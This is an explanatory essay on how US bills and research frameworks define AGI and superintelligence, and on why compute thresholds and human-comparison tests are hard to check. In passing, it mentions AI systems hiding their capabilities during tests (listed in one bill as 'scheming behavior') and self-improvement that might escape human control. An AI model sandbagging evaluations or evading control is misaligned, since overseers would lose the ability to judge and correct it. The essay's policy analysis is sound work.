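Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 (2025) refers to AGI without defining it, though it does define "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The section requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose members include the vice chiefs of the armed services. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, adversaries' pursuit of it, and ways for humans to override advanced systems. In place of a statutory definition, Lawfare uses what it calls the common understanding, that AGI is AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking.

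An earlier Senate bill for a similar committee, *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as opposed to narrow systems built for specific tasks. The word "potential" is a problem because someone could argue that today's models have the potential to do almost anything after enough further training. The final law leaves AGI undefined, but this does little harm because the committee only has to plan and report, and no fines depend on the definition.

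The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad goals.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
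- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Most writers would call the middle condition AGI rather than superintelligence, because a system can meet it by matching humans. The last condition covers something like self-improvement, but it is so heavily qualified ("potentially", "could plausibly") that it is hard to know what evidence would show that a system fails it.

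The bill's main duties would apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system meets the definition of superintelligence. Those developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill uses the term only to set out what the programme must study and plan for, including possible nationalisation.

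*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, so what it bans depends on how it defines the term. According to the sponsors' summary, violators would face up to twenty years in prison if they are people and a "corporate death penalty" if they are companies. A system would count as superintelligence if it could match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

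The summary's wording about human performance is close to Hawley and Blumenthal's, but it replaces "most" with "a broad range" and doesn't also require autonomy or self-modification. Today's best models already match people at a broad range of tasks, including programming, translation and mathematics, so a prosecutor could argue that they are superintelligent under this wording. The sponsors presumably don't intend that. The full bill may define superintelligence more narrowly than its summary does. If it doesn't, the courts would have to decide where to draw the line between an ordinary product and a serious crime.

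The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which had not become law by early December 2026, defines a "frontier developer" by computing power. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the term covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that these developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The bill also defines other categories of developer. A federal draft from June 2026 covered only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, a start-up funded by investors and with little revenue could have trained one of the world's largest models without having to meet any of these requirements.

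### Checking, gaming and outgrowing a definition

These texts use four kinds of trigger, and each has different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Example | How to check it | How to game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | AGI in OpenAI's charter | Test many tasks against an agreed group of people | Choose favourable tasks or weak human baselines | People's work and expectations change |
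| Economic value | $100 billion in profits | Read audited accounts | Delay sales or move costs between products | Inflation makes the sum easier to reach |
| Computing power | 10^26 training operations | Count chips, speed and time | Stop just below the line | Better methods need less computing |
| Named dangerous ability | Subverting a shutdown mechanism | Test for that ability | Test half-heartedly | New dangers are missing from the list |

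Computing power is the easiest of these to check in advance. Suppose a company has 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach a total of 10^26 after about 96 days. The company can calculate this before it starts, and a regulator could roughly estimate it from the company's chip purchases and electricity use. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 10^26 threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial AI.

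Training compute is only a proxy for ability, however, and the relationship between the two changes over time. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The new model would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a model run for longer on each question, and neither necessarily adds much to the training total. Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. A trigger based on wind speed is easy to check, but a slow, wet storm can flood a city without setting it off.

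Someone therefore has to keep updating the definition. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce increase the thresholds by rule. This would help when ordinary companies start to cross them, but not when small models become dangerous and the thresholds have to be lowered.

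Definitions that name dangerous abilities are closer to what lawmakers fear. If a model breaks into a protected network during a test, that proves it has the ability. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The model may also hide what it can do, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists as a form of "scheming behavior". A developer that would rather not find an ability has little reason to look hard for it, which is a good argument for independent testers.

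A list of dangers can also be too broad. The same bill counts any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" as a loss-of-control scenario, which would include a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three. Definitions of harm also differ. FPF notes that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from a "single incident", a condition that the June federal draft left out. A model that helped a thousand criminals each do moderate damage might therefore be a catastrophic risk under the draft but not under the state laws.

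### Whether "human-level" belongs in law

The best argument for leaving human-level AI out of a law is that people should be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. A company can work out how much computing a training run will use before it begins, but it can compare a model with people only once there is a model to test. Under a ban on developing human-level AI, the company might therefore learn that it had broken the law only after it had developed the model.

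Experts also disagree about what counts as AGI, according to *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (Sexton, 2025), a memo for lawmakers from the think tank Third Way. Sexton defines AGI as the first AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 model was AGI in 2025, while others want a system that can also act in the physical world. If a statute had simply said "AGI", these experts could have disagreed about whether it already applied in 2025.

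Danger also does not depend on whether an AI is human-level in general. A narrow system that designed pathogens could be extremely dangerous even if it couldn't write a letter. An AI that matched the average office worker at every task might be fairly harmless if it ran slowly and under supervision.

However, some of the effects that lawmakers care about do depend on a comparison with people. Employers can replace staff once a machine does the work well enough and cheaply enough, however much computing went into training it. Generality is also a danger in itself, because a system that matched people at most tasks could probably do many harmful things that nobody had thought to list. And if a law mentions only 10^26 operations, officials don't know what the threshold is for, so they can't tell when it has stopped working.

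The arguments against defining AI by comparison with humans are much weaker when officials use the definition only to know what to watch for than when it determines who goes to prison or pays a fine. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gets this division about right. It uses a numerical threshold for the legal duties and a human comparison for the research, although the threshold will need regular revision.

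Lawmakers could also compare AI with people on one task at a time. A law might cover any model that finds serious flaws in unfamiliar software as often as professional security testers do, given the same programs and the same time. Regulators could run that test in a few weeks without deciding whether the model was intelligent in general.

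## Why a definition covering all intellectual tasks is hard to test

Comparing an AI system with people on a single task is manageable. The broadest definitions of human-level AI require the same comparison on every intellectual task, and in full they look something like this:

> For every task t in T, the system does at least as well as human h, at a cost of no more than c.

T is the set of tasks, h is the person or people to compare the system with, and c is a limit on cost. A tester has to choose all three before starting, and each choice can change the result. Requiring the system to succeed at every task also makes the test almost impossible to pass, even for a system that should pass.

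### Which tasks count

There is no agreed list of intellectual tasks. Official databases of work are the obvious place to start, but they are long. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind count 232 work activities in the American database O*NET and about 14,000 skills in its European counterpart, ESCO. In their view, the full list may be too long to use, but there may be no principled way to shorten it.

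Another option is to list mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, instead of jobs. The leading psychological theories group these abilities into only ten to twenty broad categories. But psychologists drew up the categories for people, so they may leave out things that only machines can do. It's also unclear whether an AI system that does well on a memory test will do well at work that requires memory. In *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) compiled a list of abilities from several earlier ones and admitted that any such list is "inherently ad hoc to some degree".

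The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Drafting a contract could be one task or fifty, one for each kind of contract. A system that can draft everything except shipping contracts would probably pass the single task but fail one of the fifty, so someone who wants a system to fail can keep dividing tasks into narrower ones.

Many definitions leave out physical work, often by counting only what a person could do remotely. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* argues that this boundary is blurred. An event planner can do most of the job on a computer but will probably do it worse without visiting the venue. Toner also describes a senior chemist who could, in theory, advise a younger colleague by video call, but whose advice draws on forty or fifty years of handling equipment.

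T also changes over time. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that people once saw memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, and both are now trivial for machines. Work changes too, partly because of AI. If T means whatever people do for a living at the time of the test, it will come to include new jobs, such as checking the output of AI systems, that exist because AI can't yet do them. Fixing the list of tasks at a certain date avoids this, but the list then slowly becomes outdated.

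### Which humans

According to the newsletter One Useful Thing, non-specialists score about 35% on MMLU, a long quiz covering many subjects, while experts score about 90% in their own fields. A system that scored 60% would be well above human level when compared with non-specialists but well below it when compared with experts.

The choice of human baseline can shift the date of human-level performance by decades. AI Impacts found that AI took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level at draughts, and about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. It took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* addresses this problem by dividing AGI into three levels. Weak AGI performs tasks at the average human level,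 partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level, and full AGI performs roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or above.

In most definitions, h is a different person for each task, so no human being is human-level in this sense. Even "the median adult" is a composite of different people. If twenty skills were unrelated, only about one person in a million would be at or above the median in all of them (0.5^20). Skills tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, but most people would still be below the median in at least one.

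The standard is higher still if h can be an organisation. A company can design an airliner, which no single employee could do, so designing an airliner belongs in T only if h can be a team.

### What it may cost, and under what conditions

In a study of AI timelines from 2016, Luke Muehlhauser took Müller and Bostrom's loose definition of HLMI and put a number on each part of it. He also showed how someone with a different purpose might choose different numbers:

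| Purpose | Occupations | Human baseline | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general milestone | 95% of those on the official US list | Median-skilled worker | Up to 6 months | Up to 10,000 times the worker's |
| Effects on jobs | 70% | Median-skilled worker | 12 months | The same as the worker's |
| Loss of control over AI | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation | 90th-percentile worker | 1 month | Any |

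The cost limits are very far apart. If a worker earns $50,000 a year, a system limited to 10,000 times that cost could cost $500 million a year and still count as HLMI, although hardly any employer would buy it. Its price would take about 13 years to fall to the worker's level if it halved every year, or four years if it fell tenfold every year.

AI Impacts (2014) argues that the two kinds of limit are useful for different questions. Human-level AI at any price matters for how people will react to it and whether it might acquire resources illicitly, while jobs and economic growth depend on when it is available at a human price. A price limit also interacts with quality, since machines that gave slightly worse haircuts for almost nothing might replace every hairdresser without ever matching their skill.

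Test results also depend on which tools are allowed and how many attempts the system gets. Morris and colleagues compare a model with people who have no tools, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since in practice both would have calculators and search engines. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. That is nearly as good as solving it every time if someone can easily recognise the right answer, but of little use if nobody can.

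The tester's skill also affects the result. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in the phrasing, length or format of a request can turn success into failure. So a system may fail at a task it can do because of how the tester wrote the request.

Test results also depend on what the AI system can access. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances using several awkward university websites, partly outdated guidance, and knowledge of whom to ask for an exception. A new employee would have months to learn all this. An AI system given only the written guidance is taking a harder test, and failing it would be weak evidence of what the system could do after the same months in the office.

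### Why "every" is so demanding

A system that can do 990 out of 1,000 intellectual tasks does not meet the definition, even though it would be extremely useful.

Mistakes in testing make this much worse. Suppose a system meets the standard on 100 tasks, but each test wrongly fails a qualified system 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system has a 0.95^100 chance of passing all 100 tests, or about 0.6%. To give it a 95% chance, the testers would have to reduce the error rate on each test to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the errors instead all came from a single cause, such as one badly written marking guide, the chance of passing could be as high as 95% without any such reduction.

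Testers could allow a second attempt at each test. If the errors are again independent, a qualified system passes all 100 tests about 78% of the time. But second attempts also help unqualified systems. If a system can't do a task but has a 20% chance of passing the test by luck, a second attempt raises that chance to 36%.

Testers could instead lower the pass mark to 90 out of 100. The qualified system would then pass about 99% of the time, but many systems that don't meet the definition would pass too. A system that could never do five of the tasks would still pass about two-thirds of the time. This may be a sensible standard, and two of the forecasting definitions also require only about 90%, but it no longer requires a system to be able to do every task.

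One clear failure shows that a system doesn't meet the definition, but passing a sample of tasks doesn't prove that it does. If testers chose 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and tested them perfectly, the system that can do 990 would pass them all about 35% of the time. When a system passes all 100, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than about 3% of tasks. On a list as long as ESCO's, it could still fail at around 400 skills.

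### The minimum and the average

A test that requires success at every task looks only at the system's worst result. Averages allow strength in one area to make up for weakness in another. Consider an invented job with four tasks, where a score of 1 means the system does as well as the person who now does the work:

| Task | Hours a week | Wage per hour | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | 20 | $20 | 1.4 |
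| Calculations | 4 | $20 | 5.0 |
| Negotiating with clients | 12 | $100 | 0.6 |
| Inspecting sites | 4 | $20 | 0.2 |

The minimum is 0.2, so the system is far below human level. The simple average is 1.8, which puts the same system far above it. The average weighted by hours is 1.4. The average weighted by total wages is 0.96, just short of human level, because the negotiations account for most of the pay.

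The simple average is especially misleading here, because most of it comes from the calculations. Being five times as good as a person at arithmetic doesn't help with a site inspection. If no task could score more than 1, the average would drop to 0.7. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff made a related criticism of averages across different tests. She argued that 80% accuracy may be good enough for botanists classifying irises, but that someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat needs 99% or more.

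Which figure to use depends on the question. An economist estimating how much work AI could take over would want tasks weighted by hours or wages. Someone asking whether a system could run a business without people would care more about the minimum, because one task it can't do may stop everything else.

### Uneven ability

Testers can judge a person's abilities from a small sample of tasks because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who can pass a law exam can almost certainly read a clock. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing in people, and that the scores predict later academic performance.

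AI systems break this pattern because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, an unevenness often called jaggedness. In Toner's example from about 2024, leading models got around half of a set of PhD-level questions right but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

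Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. They limit the result to between -3 and 3 to reduce the effect of extreme scores. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. It is zero if the result is the same for every task, even if the model is worse than the average person at all of them, so a low index doesn't mean that a model is good.

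In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in a mathematics competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles. Its average score (0.49) was above human level, but its lowest score was not. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so it was above the human average in both, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The paper acknowledges that two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The scores also use different baselines, experts for the mathematics and people in general for the puzzles.

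The causes of uneven ability are hard to find. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a neural network on an artificial task in which the researchers knew every step. To predict the next board in a series, the network had to compute certain sums from the current board. It learned to do this more reliably in some cases than in others, which explained some of its wrong predictions but not all of them. In a large model, researchers rarely know the intermediate steps, so they can't predict where the gaps will be.

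A machine that passes every short task may still fail at a long job. If a job has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, all twenty succeed only about 36% of the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that people can monitor their own work and recover from mistakes, so they may finish a long job more reliably than a machine that is better at each step. A list of tasks would therefore have to include whole projects, which are slow and expensive to test.

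AI's abilities may remain uneven across tasks. Toner expects AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, where someone can put all the relevant information into text, and where nobody is trying to trick the system. Business strategy, university administration and military work each lack at least one of these conditions. But Toner thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to persist, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

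Until then, people will keep reaching different conclusions about the same system. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice seems closely related to how capable they think AI is overall.

### Why the label arrives late

Muehlhauser also argued that AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that reaches the human standard in the last occupation required to count as human-level will probably be vastly superhuman in many or most of the others by then. If AI reached human level at its final task in 2030, it would have been ahead at chess for 33 years, since Deep Blue's win in 1997.

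"Human-level AI" is therefore a misleading name for the first system that meets the definition. AI Impacts warns that predictions about what such a system would do may come true before any system qualifies. Morris and colleagues treat the level of AGI as the minimum level a system reaches across all skills. They also argue that much stronger performance in a few areas could transform society long before that minimum reaches human level.

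Muehlhauser also thought that AI might "woosh" past most milestones of this kind, unless the abilities most relevant to improving AI were the last to reach human level. If those abilities came early, AI could help close the remaining gaps.

How much the delay matters depends on which task AI masters last. If that task is minor, such as judging perfumes, the label "human-level" will come years after AI can do all the tasks people care about. If it is something like planning a long project and noticing when it has gone wrong, the delay will be informative, because a system that can't do this may still need people to supervise most of its work.

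AI Impacts considered a looser definition, under which a human-level machine is one that is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some tasks and worse than a person at others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman under this definition.

### An attempt to cover every task mathematically

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid lists altogether. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything an agent can interact with. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Chess fits this description, and so does writing a novel if someone rewards the result. They then defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

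Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

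The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justified favoring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

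By this measure Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. A simple program that learns by trial and error scores higher.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every program shorter than the best one found. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can tell which ones (the halting problem). Finding a short program therefore shows only that K(μ) is no higher than that program's length.

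Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. The argument also holds for human-level AI. Its definition can be clear even if testers can only gather partial evidence that a system meets it.

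Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the idea into a test. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used each program as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. Shorter programs come up more often by chance, so they automatically get more weight in the average. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, to avoid the halting problem. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that a random agent would score about zero.

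But the choice of programming language affects the score. A language that handles lists easily makes list problems shorter and so gives them more weight, while one built around logic favours logic problems. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any agent a computer could run, some choice of language brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. Even an agent that always presses the same button could score near the maximum if the language gives most of the weight to a world that permanently stops all rewards as soon as the agent does anything else. Hutter, one of the measure's inventors, thus helped to show that it is "entirely subjective".

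These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple ones would make little difference to very capable agents. That may be true in practice, but there is still no accepted rule for which languages count as natural. The weighting is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

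We also learn little about human-level AI from this measure, because it is a weighted average over all tasks in which the ones people care about hardly count. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. Describing contract law or nursing would surely take far more. Legg and Hutter said they didn't know how well a person would score on their measure, and that the person might not do much better than some learning programs.

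### Is the whole project a mistake?

Some critics think no choice of tasks, people and costs would help, because intelligence isn't a single quantity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Rosenbloom likewise replaces the single quantity with a space of different kinds of intelligence. Its three main levels are acting sensibly in the moment, learning over a lifetime, and a fuller set of abilities that includes language, self-awareness and working with others.

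This is a strong objection to averages, which only make sense if there is some way to trade one ability against another. It's much weaker against a definition that requires every task. If a system does at least as well as people at each task separately, nobody needs to add up the results or agree on what intelligence is, which is the definition's main attraction. But a test that requires every task can't be passed, so a tester who wants a passable test has to choose weights.

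Another objection is that no benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a way of scoring them) can stand for general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks of "general" ability are arbitrary and incomplete, like a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. GLUE is a test of language understanding whose creators chose its tasks from about thirty suggestions by colleagues, partly according to licensing and file formats. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

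Raji and colleagues question the construct validity of these benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what people say they measure. A high GLUE score shows that a system can do the GLUE tasks. Microsoft claimed much more in 2021, when it called beating people on GLUE's successor an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues think adding more tasks wouldn't solve this, because the set would still be incomplete. They would prefer tests of specific, practical tasks, along with close study of where and why systems fail.

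Passing a benchmark doesn't prove that a system has general ability, but a benchmark can still rule it out, since a system that fails an easy language test doesn't understand language as well as people do. Choosing tasks at random from a broad list would make the test less arbitrary, although the list would still reflect a particular country and time.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as an aim. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

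- People seem to agree on a goal because they use the same word for it.
- Vague concepts lead to bad experiments.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- "Generality" becomes an excuse to put off deciding what a system is for.
- The field shuts out other disciplines and the people its products affect.

They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. They can't rule out that better definitions of AGI would avoid the traps, but they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many, and that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht similarly worries that claims of imminent AGI distract from what AI is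 already doing to society.

This is a reasonable case against organising a research field around AGI, but not against forecasting AGI, because people often need to forecast things that nobody should aim for, such as recessions. However, the false appearance of agreement is a problem for forecasting too.

The best defence of the concept is that a vague term can be useful if it has clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, for example, but a man with no hair clearly is. Deep Blue was clearly not human-level AI, while a system that could do the work of every hospital, law firm and building site better and for less money clearly would be. In 1990 a forecaster could sensibly have asked whether anything like that would exist within a century, without deciding whether a system that passes 990 out of 1,000 tasks counts as human-level.

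Toner accepts this but thinks it no longer helps much. In a 2026 essay, she compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is useful to point at from far away but not from inside. AI's abilities have improved so unevenly that today's best systems already meet some definitions and fall well short of others. If the abilities had improved evenly, AI would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Serious people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived or is still a decade or more away.

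The vagueness matters more for short-range forecasts than for long-range ones. If the easiest reasonable definition is met eight years before the hardest, the gap hardly affects a forecast of AGI in fifty years, but it makes a forecast of AGI in five years almost meaningless. Toner suggests naming the specific change one has in mind, such as AI that can do all AI research, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

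## Tests of general ability and what they show

Nobody can test every intellectual task, so any measure of generality has to use a sample. Some researchers have written frameworks that list the abilities a general system should have and the people to compare it with, but leave many of the test questions for others to write. Other groups have built scored tests, which give firmer numbers but cover a narrower range of abilities.

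### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. The framework, from Google DeepMind, gives each system two ratings, one for generality (narrow or general) and one for performance. This is where the general systems of 2023 stood:

| Level | Standard of performance | General systems in 2023 |
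|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

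"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets a rating if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most other tasks. A system does not have to do physical work or be in use, but it must be able to learn new tasks and recognise when to ask a person for help.

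The scale is most useful for sorting out rival claims, because people who disagree about whether AGI exists may have different levels in mind. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that chatbots were already AGI, which fits the level called Emerging AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher.

The framework doesn't include a test, though, and Morris and colleagues call their own ratings approximate. Fletcher and Khan object that it leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize it for giving generality only two values. A system competent at 55% of cognitive tasks and one competent at 99% would both be Competent AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters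 and how varied those tasks are.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores AI systems against that standard as a percentage. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points.

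| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into smaller abilities, which have their own points. For example, one of the ten points for reasoning is for working out an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong", and GPT-5 did not get that point. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the week.

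*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the total, like any average, hides the zero. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If memory storage, speed and working memory counted double, it would score 49%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is much better evidence than the 57% figure, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain and so would not score lower than GPT-4 under any weights.

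The human baseline for a score of 100% is mastery of everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is more than having a college degree, so an ordinary graduate would presumably fall short of the AGI standard. Evaluators grade the systems by hand from descriptions and examples, so two careful graders could reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

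GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, so these scores reflect the state of AI in 2025. The mathematics score can't measure further progress, because GPT-5 already had full marks for calculus and geometry at the level of a good student. Even a system that settles famous open problems can't score higher.

### Profiles instead of totals

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's newer framework, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the system and a large sample of people the same private tasks, several for each faculty, under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The result for each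 faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms, and the framework does not combine these results into a total.

The human baseline would be a demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, which is very different from the skilled adults of the 2023 framework. Few people in such a sample would be lawyers, so a system could outperform 99% of the sample at drafting a contract and still be worse than most lawyers. The top of the scale would also be imprecise, because in a sample of 1,000 the 99th percentile depends on about ten people.

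A measured baseline improves on a tester's idea of a well-educated adult. But the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained on them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

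### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests how well a system copes with something new. Each puzzle is now a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best model scored about 30% in July.

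To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out anyone who gave up on that level. The players solved every game as a group, but not every player solved every game.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, the best AI score was 0.26%. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened next:

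| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The test was nearly impossible for AI models at first, but a little over five months later the best scores were nearly perfect. Other models did much worse, including a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October that scored 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 5.81% on the new games. A high score on the old puzzles is therefore little evidence that a model will do well on the new games.

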